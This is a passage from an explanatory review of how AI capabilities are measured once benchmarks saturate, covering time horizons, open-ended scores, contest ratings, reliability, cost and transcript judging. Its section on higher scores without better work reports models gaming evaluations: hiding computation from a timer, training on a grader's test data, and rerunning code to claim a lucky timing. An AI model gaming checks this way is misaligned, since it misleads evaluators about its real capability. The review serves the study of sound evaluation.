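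The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length, which supports METR's assumption. Between 2 and 30 minutes, though, it is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predict results left out of the fit better than the straight line does.

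Fithian's correction makes the growth in time horizons after o1 look even faster relative to the growth before it. In Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 had 40 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.6 had 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the flat part of the curve, so it took less improvement in capability than the tenfold rise suggests.

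The difference remains across the wide interval for Opus 4.6. A horizon of 5 hours would give a doubling time of 4.8 months for the second period, and 66 hours would give 2.1 months, both shorter than 6.3 months. However, the comparison uses three models and ignores the uncertainty about the first two.

Whether growth is still speeding up is less clear. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes another reanalysis of METR's data with item response theory, which fitted four growth trajectories. One was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant doubling time. Another was a quadratic curve, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. All four fitted the data equally well. They differ most at their ends, where METR's estimates are least certain.

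If the trend is a straight line, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. If it is a quadratic curve, the horizon gets there between July 2028 and March 2032. According to the same reanalysis, METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because METR's curve ignores how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty.

METR's doubling times are more trustworthy than its horizons in hours if its estimates of human times are off by a similar factor at all task lengths. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long, but the time between doublings would stay the same. Errors of this size are plausible when someone applies the horizon to a real job. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times as fast as the generally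 skilled programmers whose times METR uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also suggests shorter horizons, estimating that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

Errors that affect only the longest tasks don't cancel in this way. If METR had overestimated the length of those tasks by a factor of two, the measured horizons of the newest models would be up to twice as long as they should be, while those of older models would barely change. Recent growth would then be overstated by as much as one doubling. Such an error is a real possibility because METR relied on estimates for 26 of its 31 long tasks.

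METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Its original suite gave a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, but METR can't say how TH1.1 would have changed that figure because it didn't re-estimate time horizons for models from before 2023.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

In November 2026, METR published the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, which reports public models' results on longer tasks (TH2). Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

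Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR estimates the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially in the updated plot. This makes it less likely that the rapid growth in the spring came only from a handful of the longest tasks in TH1.1. The length of the horizons in hours is still uncertain because it depends on estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

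METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, finding none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers have made rapid progress in programming and mathematics partly because software can check answers automatically, which lets them train a model on a vast number of attempts. They have no comparable way to train a model to choose a promising research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

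Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed these tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He said researchers need to do much more work to fully understand such abilities.

Unlike the spring results, the evaluation-design task provides evidence of what models can't yet do. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. If it fails all 30, the limit is about 10%. The task can't yet rank the models because they all score zero. The results also depend on what METR's staff regard as useful, and other researchers might apply a lower standard.

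Tasks that need research judgement are also hard to place on a scale of human time. Suppose a model can complete most programming tasks that take a person two days, but can't design a useful evaluation however many times it tries, even though that also takes a person two days. No single time horizon describes the model's performance on both kinds of task. METR can report the results separately, but the programming horizon then provides little evidence about how well the model does research that needs judgement.

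### The price of a longer suite

In a January article on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warned that many readers overstate how precise time horizons are. Before the most recent models, the error was typically about a factor of two in either direction. We can roughly calculate what the same precision would require for a model with a much longer horizon.

Suppose the horizon *h* is 64 hours, and doubling a task's length halves the model's odds of success. A task near the horizon then provides about 0.12 units of Fisher information about log₂ *h*. Thirty-two unrelated tasks of this kind provide 3.8 units, which gives a standard error of about half a doubling. The 95% interval therefore extends one doubling in each direction, from 32 to 128 hours.

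About half of the human attempts at the more demanding tasks in METR's original suite failed, so an evaluator should plan for at least two human attempts at each new task to get one successful time. For 32 tasks of 64 hours each, two attempts per task take 4,096 hours, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones. That is 1.6 times the total for all the human attempts behind METR's original suite. If horizons double every four months, the same precision takes eight times as many hours a year later. METR's resources are already limited, and it tells readers of its tracker that it may skip some models.

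Estimating how long tasks take humans costs much less than timing people on them, and METR used estimates for most of its long tasks in TH1.1. How this affects the horizon depends on the kind of mistake the estimators make. If they guess too high on some tasks and too low on others, the errors largely average out over 32 tasks. But adding tasks won't correct the error if they consistently underestimate how long big projects take, as people who plan such projects often do. Timing people on even a few of the longest tasks would show which kind of error is more likely.

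Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are the least reliable part of a time horizon measured on very long tasks. Even when those estimates are in doubt, an evaluator can still rank models by their passes and failures, which don't depend on the estimates.

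## Tasks whose score has no fixed maximum

METR needs ever longer tasks because a model either passes or fails each one, and a pass doesn't show how much more the model could have done. Evaluators can avoid this problem with an *open-ended measure*, a score with no fixed maximum, such as how fast a model can make a program run. They also have models compete against each other and set research problems that nobody has solved. All of these measures can still saturate, meaning that they stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.

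### Speeding up a program

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x over the starting code. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

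Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also gives 16.5x for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34x for Opus 4.6. The task clearly separated three successive models. By then, Anthropic had stopped reporting its tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer distinguished recent generations.

Human performance no longer provides a useful reference point for this score, because nobody knows how long a researcher would need to reach 52x, or whether one could. The task belongs to a suite that Anthropic uses to check whether a model still falls short of a high level of AI research skill. The suite's thresholds are based on what a skilled person achieves in a given time. Mythos Preview cleared the four-hour and eight-hour thresholds on every task and the 40-hour threshold on two tasks out of three. Anthropic therefore treats the suite as saturated, even though the open-ended scores were still rising.

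The speed-up must also have a limit, because the computer has to do some minimum amount of work. If the fastest possible version takes 1% as long as the starting code, no model can exceed 100x, and the evaluator may not know the limit exists. Part of the apparent headroom comes from the choice of unit. Speed-ups of 16.5x, 34x and 52x remove 94.0%, 97.1% and 98.1% of the running time, and those percentages look like scores on a nearly saturated benchmark.

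Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute multiple, since it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing models on the same code is more informative.

### What a further 1% costs

METR (2026) proposes a way to compare models with people on code that people have already optimized. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find cheap gains quickly and then slow down, so they do better than people on budgets below the horizon and worse on budgets above it.

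METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight specified graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what people pay for an improvement, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending about 140 hours on changes that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge also estimated the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. The judge's estimates were well below what the contributors remembered, so METR scaled them up and settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

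METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, for model usage and experiments, to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again, so their horizons are $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a speed-up of about 4%.

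These gains are much smaller than Anthropic's 52x because the contributors had already made the program about 30 times as fast. The early records were cheap for people too, at around $200 per 1% improvement, mostly because contributors brought in known techniques. A model that started from the 45-minute version could have made the same easy gains.

The horizon in dollars depends heavily on the estimate of human costs, which is the weakest part of the method. METR recalculated the horizon under three assumptions about these costs. The table also gives each model's speed-up at the crossing point, calculated by dividing the horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% speed-up.

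| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speed-up there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the speed-up at the crossing point should be more stable than the horizon. That holds if human work costs more than $2,500 per 1%, where the horizons roughly quadruple and the speed-ups barely change. It doesn't hold if human work costs less, and at $1,000 per 1% both figures fall sharply and the order of the two models reverses. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort because it couldn't count the research papers and conversations behind many ideas. This makes the lower rows more plausible than the top one.

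An expenditure horizon can also disappear. For the better models, each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. People's returns were much steadier. If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, the agent and human curves would never cross. METR would then have to report the cost of each 1% gain directly, as it does for people.

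Until then, the result applies only to the tested models and only to agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR tested only older models, not Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### Higher scores without better work

A model that finds a loophole in a pass-or-fail task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's suite, gains one undeserved pass, but a loophole in an open-ended task can produce an enormous score that distorts the average. If nine attempts give a genuine 50x and a tenth gives a bogus 5,000x, the average is 545x.

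In the training-code task, Mythos Preview exploited a loophole by moving the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. The timer then measured little more than looking up a finished answer. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded attempts like these, and people checked every top-scoring attempt by hand.

Chance can raise a score as well. In separate optimization work described in the system card, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving the code, most of them reruns of the same program to get a lucky timing. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds and recorded 7.473 as a new best. That is 1.4% faster with no change to the code, almost as much as Opus 4.8's whole gain on NanoGPT. To guard against this, METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

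Some of the surviving gains were real but too fragile to be useful. Both leading models used tricks that worked only because they were tuned to the exact target, such as switching off part of the training just before the finish. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas fit to adopt. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, which leaves useful gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

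### Ratings from contests

A contest needs no fixed target, because a model can always meet a stronger opponent. Chess organizations rate players with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and AI evaluators have borrowed it. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so *E*_A is 1/1.316, or 76%. This is the formula of item response theory with an opponent in place of an item, so a rating of 2,000 likewise has no meaning outside the group of players who produced it.

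After each game, the system moves a player's rating by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a factor of 20, the favourite in this example gains about 5 points for a win and drops about 15 for a loss. The rating settles where gains and losses balance.

Ratings follow the same formula as items, so weak opponents cause the same problem as easy items. The table shows how precisely 100 games measure a player's lead over an opponent of known strength, ignoring draws.

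| Lead in points | Expected score | Standard error after 100 games | Chance of winning all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 35 | almost nil |
| 200 | 76.0% | 41 | almost nil |
| 400 | 90.9% | 60 | almost nil |
| 800 | 99.0% | 175 | 37% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 550 | 90% |

A model that leads all others by 800 rating points or more will often win every game, and then the results set no upper limit on its rating. Adding more games helps much less than adding an opponent of similar strength, but the strongest model in the world may have no such opponent. Some games also have a ceiling of their own. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so they get the same rating however much better one is at everything else.

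In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final, but both could still improve a great deal, since specialized chess programs could easily have beaten either. Four straight wins are weak evidence about the size of o3's lead. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent would win four straight games a third of the time, and the result doesn't rule out a lead close to zero.

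A chess win has a clear meaning because the rules decide it. On LMArena, a public website, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. These votes produce ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. But voters may prefer an answer for its length or friendly tone, and may miss mistakes in a subject they don't know well. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

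Votes can also understate a large difference in capability when most of the questions people ask are easy. Suppose two models both answer 90% of the questions perfectly, so voters choose between them at random, and the stronger model wins every vote on the other 10%. It gets 55% of the votes, a rating lead of only 35 points. On the hard questions alone, its lead would be too large to measure.

Anthropic provides more recent evidence of how much the opponent matters, using an AI judge instead of human voters. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, chose between the model's step and the human's. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

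On the Elo scale, 64% is a lead of 100 points over the human moves, but Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. On another 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time, which is a deficit of about 240 points. The first set is useful for comparing one model with the next, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than the people it worked with.

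### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics offer a different kind of headroom, because nobody knows the answers yet and there are always more problems. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of them, and they have become a popular test of AI. But reports of AI solutions give little idea of how often models succeed, since failures are rarely published. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database in which, as of January 2026, only one to two percent of attempts had succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

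A success also shows progress only if earlier models fail under the same conditions. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's geometry conjectures. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician then reproduced the result with the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. That weakens the case that the new model was more capable, although the mathematician already knew that a solution existed.

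Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that deals with both difficulties by giving every model the same problems and the same budget. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and hard. A model may try each problem only once, and it can spend up to $300 and work for up to 72 hours on it. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

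GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Those four models differ in mathematical ability. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath. Lee puts Sol two points below Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Erdős problems are so hard that scores at or near zero hide such differences, as happens with weak models on any very difficult benchmark. A score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.3%, with 95% confidence, so even Astra's 3% isn't clearly better than a score of 0. If Astra and one of the others were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would solve both about a quarter of the time.

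Astra's two successes were probably not luck, judging by further attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report every solution the model found, including those from less systematic attempts with larger budgets.

| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
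| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but the budget still greatly affected its score. Its two solutions in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247, so with a limit of $200 it would probably have scored zero like the rest. With a limit of $500 it would have scored three, because it also disproved problem 1 in that run for $405. It could spend that much only because Adamczewski and Bloom initially calculated its spending at another model's lower prices. They did not count the solution once they knew the true cost. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of problems solved from two to five.

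Some of the failures may have come from writing the proof in Lean. When OpenAI's model disproved the geometry conjecture, its argument filled 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct proof and run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean.

Human referees avoid that obstacle, and easier problems let models score above zero. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in October on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the answers. Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, and a system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. This set separates the systems well, but at least one system solved each problem, so the next generation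 may solve them all. The most informative problems are harder than these ten and easier than Bloom's 68, and the difficulty needed rises as models improve.

Even a list of open problems has a ceiling, but nobody knows exactly where it is. Some benchmarks ask the model to find a particular mathematical object, which may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in another Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, are unsolvable for this reason. The Erdős set largely avoids this because a model can also succeed by disproving a conjecture. But its problems overlap. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Bloom says a single new idea could settle all seven, though that would surprise him.

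According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This total isn't a score for any model, because the solvers didn't work under a common budget. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the company's unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems to produce that release.

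Future models may see the published solutions during training, so evaluators will have to compare them on the problems that were still open when their training data ended. If no more are solved, 51 will remain, and most current models would still score zero on those. Bloom could replace the solved problems with others from his catalogue, but he chose the original 68 as the most difficult and interesting ones still open, so solving five problems from a new list might require less capability than solving five from the original.

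## What solved tasks still reveal about capability

Saturated benchmarks can still reveal differences between models, because a pass shows only that the model got the item right. One model may solve an item on every attempt while another fails one time in ten. Two models that never fail may differ in how much compute they use or how they reach the answer. Evaluators can measure these differences on items they already have.

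### Solving an item every time

If a model solves an item with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it solves it *k* times running with probability

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ attempts succeed}) = p^k$$

A model that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing ten attempts without a failure, while a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance. The nine-point gap on a single attempt grows to more than 55 points over ten.

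*τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ2-bench, introduced this stricter score as pass^k. To estimate it, the evaluator runs the model *n* times on an item, counts the successes *c*, and calculates the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all successes. With eight successes in ten attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 62%.

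The stricter score makes a difference in reliability easier to see, but the evaluator still needs enough attempts to establish that difference. To show with 95% confidence that a model solves an item more than 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a failure, or about 3,000 for 99.9%.

The formula applies to each item separately and can mislead badly when applied to a benchmark's average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested each model 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them. It actually did so on 47.5%, because its chance of success varied widely between tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, nine points below Claude Opus 5, but passed all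 20 attempts on only 17.6% of tasks, 30 points below.

Models with almost the same average success rate can still differ in this way. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, about one percentage point more than Kimi K3, but its success rate varied more from task to task. If *p* is a model's success rate on a task, the chance of solving a randomly chosen task twice in a row is the average of *p*², which equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the rates between tasks. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply a chance of roughly 55% for Astra and 45% for Kimi K3.

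A stricter counting rule can therefore bring scores below a benchmark's ceiling without any change to the items. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 11% of them every time. But requiring success on every attempt also magnifies faults in the test. If the simulated customer or the grader spoils 1% of attempts at random, a perfect model will pass 99% of single attempts but pass all 20 on only 82% of the tasks.

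### Time horizons at 80% and 99%

Marcus sees headroom in METR's tasks at 80% and 95% success. This is part of his larger argument that a 50% horizon doesn't measure reliability, which he regards as the key problem with generative AI. Without data at 95% or 99%, he writes, nobody knows whether the curves will keep rising at those success rates.

METR says its tracker doesn't report a 99% horizon because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people on them reliably. Broken tasks would also matter more, since one in 100 is enough to lower the effective ceiling to 99%.

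METR does publish 80% horizons. They have the advantage that they usually fall within the range of its tasks, whereas the 50% horizons of the strongest models lie near or beyond the end. But METR reads both from the same fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

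where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, here with natural logarithms. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. Anything that distorts *h* or β distorts all of these figures, so an 80% horizon isn't independent confirmation of a 50% one.

The curve's steepness depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. To show this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to fit the easy failures. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. The table extends both curves using the formula and assumed 80% horizons of 1.1 and 2.1 hours, which fit METR's description.

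| Success rate | Horizon from actual results | Horizon with no failures under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 4.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 16 seconds | 4.3 minutes |

The 99% horizon changes about sixteenfold, although the model's performance on longer tasks is the same in both columns. Neither figure measures what the model can do 99% of the time. METR found that using other reasonable curves could double even the 80% horizon of a recent model.

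METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is weak evidence when both horizons come from the same curve. When METR tested several kinds of curve on task families left out of the fit, the one that predicted results best had the same steepness for every model. With that curve, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two trends must match. Marcus is right that the published horizons don't establish the trend at very high reliability.

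A 50% time horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the shortfall from 100% came from tasks it never solved, and the horizon doesn't distinguish those from tasks it solved only some of the time.

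### Cost and effort

A model that solves a task on every attempt may still take different steps or use different amounts of resources each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures both kinds of variation separately from the success rate. The amount of work models need to reach the same result is often more useful for comparing them than this variation.

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions because completion alone wouldn't show how efficiently a model had learnt to solve the games, a point ARC Prize makes about Astra. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Astra, running at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A later model can hardly improve on Astra's best score of 99.9%, but it may still need fewer actions, down to the minimum that each level requires.

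The same runs show that costs are hard to interpret. Astra's run cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and $18,817 in the Provider Adapter harness, where it scored much higher. The model was the same in both, so the saving of more than a quarter is not evidence of a change in its capability.

Price also makes models harder to compare. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53 on its index of overall performance. At those settings, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. The gap may partly reflect how efficiently the models work and partly what their developers charge. Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. It used fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), but each token cost more. A developer can also cut its prices at any time without changing the model.

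Counting tokens removes the effect of price. It works best for comparing models from one developer, since developers divide text into tokens differently and a token from a larger model takes more computing. Time is no better a measure, and METR doesn't report how long agents take on its tasks because this varies greatly with the hosting company and the setup.

An evaluator must also decide how much thinking to allow the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a line through one model's results at several effort settings, and the line typically flattens as thinking time increases. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives an early example, in which a preview of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with much more computing. A cost per task taken from one setting can therefore make a model look wasteful when a cheaper setting would have done almost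 as well. Comparing two models' costs at the same score avoids this problem. The Decoder reported that in 2025 o4-mini reached 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents a task, while the older o1-pro needed about $11 for a comparable score, a gap probably too large for pricing alone to explain.

A cost comparison between two models should include only the items that both solved. Suppose the weaker model solves 50 easy items at $1 each. The stronger one solves the same items at $0.50 each and also solves 50 hard items at $3 each. Its average cost per solved item is $1.75, so it looks less efficient, even though it solved the shared items at half the cost.

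### Comparing how models reach the answer

A *transcript*, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, provides much more information than its length or cost alone. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict how well a model will do on harder ones.

Nobody could check the predictions on a truly saturated benchmark, so the researchers simulated saturation with existing models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and tried to predict the capability of each half-year's *target models* from the *reference models* of the half-year before. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. The prediction methods received only correct transcripts, from up to 100 saturated items in each domain. The researchers used item response theory to measure each model's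 capability on the remaining, harder items, and compared the results with the predictions.

The main test covered 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The baseline gave every target model the average capability of the reference models, based on the assumption that solved items can't be used to distinguish the models.

| Method | What it uses | Mean squared error |
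|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average capability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Text features | Length, hedging words, number of tool calls and similar counts | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | Numbers that represent the content of the text | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | A language model's rating of one transcript, from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | A language model's choice between two transcripts | 0.26 |

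In pairwise judging, another language model, the judge, reads two correct solutions to the same item in both orders and predicts which came from the more capable model. The researchers first have the judge compare reference models, to learn how often it picks the stronger one for a given difference in capability. Suppose it picks the stronger model 75% of the time when the difference is one unit. If it then prefers the target model to a reference model with a capability of 1 in 75% of comparisons, the target's estimated capability is 2. The researchers average these estimates across reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge's choices track capability closely, and pull the result slightly towards the reference models' average.

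Pairwise judging had a squared error 5.3 times lower than the baseline's, so a typical prediction missed by about 0.5 units instead of 1.2. It was also the only method to beat the baseline significantly on the study's main test, which penalizes confident mistakes. Embeddings and absolute scores also had significantly lower squared errors than the baseline, so they probably picked up some signal, but much less. Within individual domains, the advantage of pairwise judging was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

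The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. In the study's overall capability estimates, the average for coding rose by 1.2 units between early and late 2025. Assuming the same rise again would have predicted the early-2026 models with a squared error of about 0.14 in coding, and the same method gives 0.13 in cybersecurity. Pairwise judging had errors of 0.11 and 0.20, respectively. The comparison is rough because the overall estimates include the easy items, but it suggests that knowing only a model's release date would have given much of the improvement over the baseline. However, a trend gives every model released in the same half-year the same estimate, so it can't show that one of them is unusually strong.

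To find where the information lies, the researchers removed parts of the transcripts and repeated the judging on 40 items per domain.

| Part removed | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tool use | no tools | no tools | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Removing the reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in every domain except mathematics, where the increase could be due to chance. Removing tool use affected the error in cybersecurity but not in coding, although tool use made up about half the text in both. Removing the models' ordinary messages had no significant effect in any domain.

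This is awkward for anyone outside a company who wants to assess its newest model, because developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning. The researchers tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding and withheld every model's reasoning from the judge. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six. They didn't test closed models in the other domains.

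The simulated saturation was also milder than real saturation. Target models could fail some "saturated" items, and the judge saw no transcript for those. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and target model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. It was only 19% in coding but 118% in science, which is worse than using no transcripts. Science answers are often short, so there may be little left to compare once every model gets them right.

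One example suggests that the judge may respond more to whether an answer contains a derivation than to whether the derivation is correct. GLM-5.2 and the weaker gpt-oss-20b both solved a GPQA Diamond question about the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The judge chose GLM-5.2 in both orders because it had derived the result, while gpt-oss-20b had recalled it. But the derivation gave the sum of two squares as 1 when each of them is 1, and the judge missed the mistake. A developer could exploit this preference by training a model to write out more derivations. Length alone doesn't explain the method's success, since the text features included length and did much worse.

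Judging transcripts is cheap compared with timing experts on new tasks. Judging each half-year of models cost $55 to $105, and in coding and cybersecurity about $6 was enough to beat the baseline. Spending more didn't always help. For the mathematics models of early 2026, the error grew as the judge read more items, which suggests that the judge was repeating the same mistake.

The method also failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten historical periods that the researchers tried in mathematics and science. It failed in mathematics for models from early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and in science for models from late 2024. Older reference models increased the error. In science, for models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with reference models from 2023.

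The worst failure of pairwise judging in mathematics came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the test. The judge and the reference models all came from 2024. The squared error was 0.24 for the three target models without this kind of reasoning, but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the method underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, though that difference could be due to chance. The text features did far worse, with an average squared error of 578 across all eight models.

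## Joining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Once a model has passed an easy benchmark, evaluators can often find a harder one that it still fails. But the two scores aren't directly comparable. Evaluators can put both benchmarks on one scale by *linking* them, which means using the scores of models tested on both to work out how much harder one is than the other.

### Linking two benchmarks

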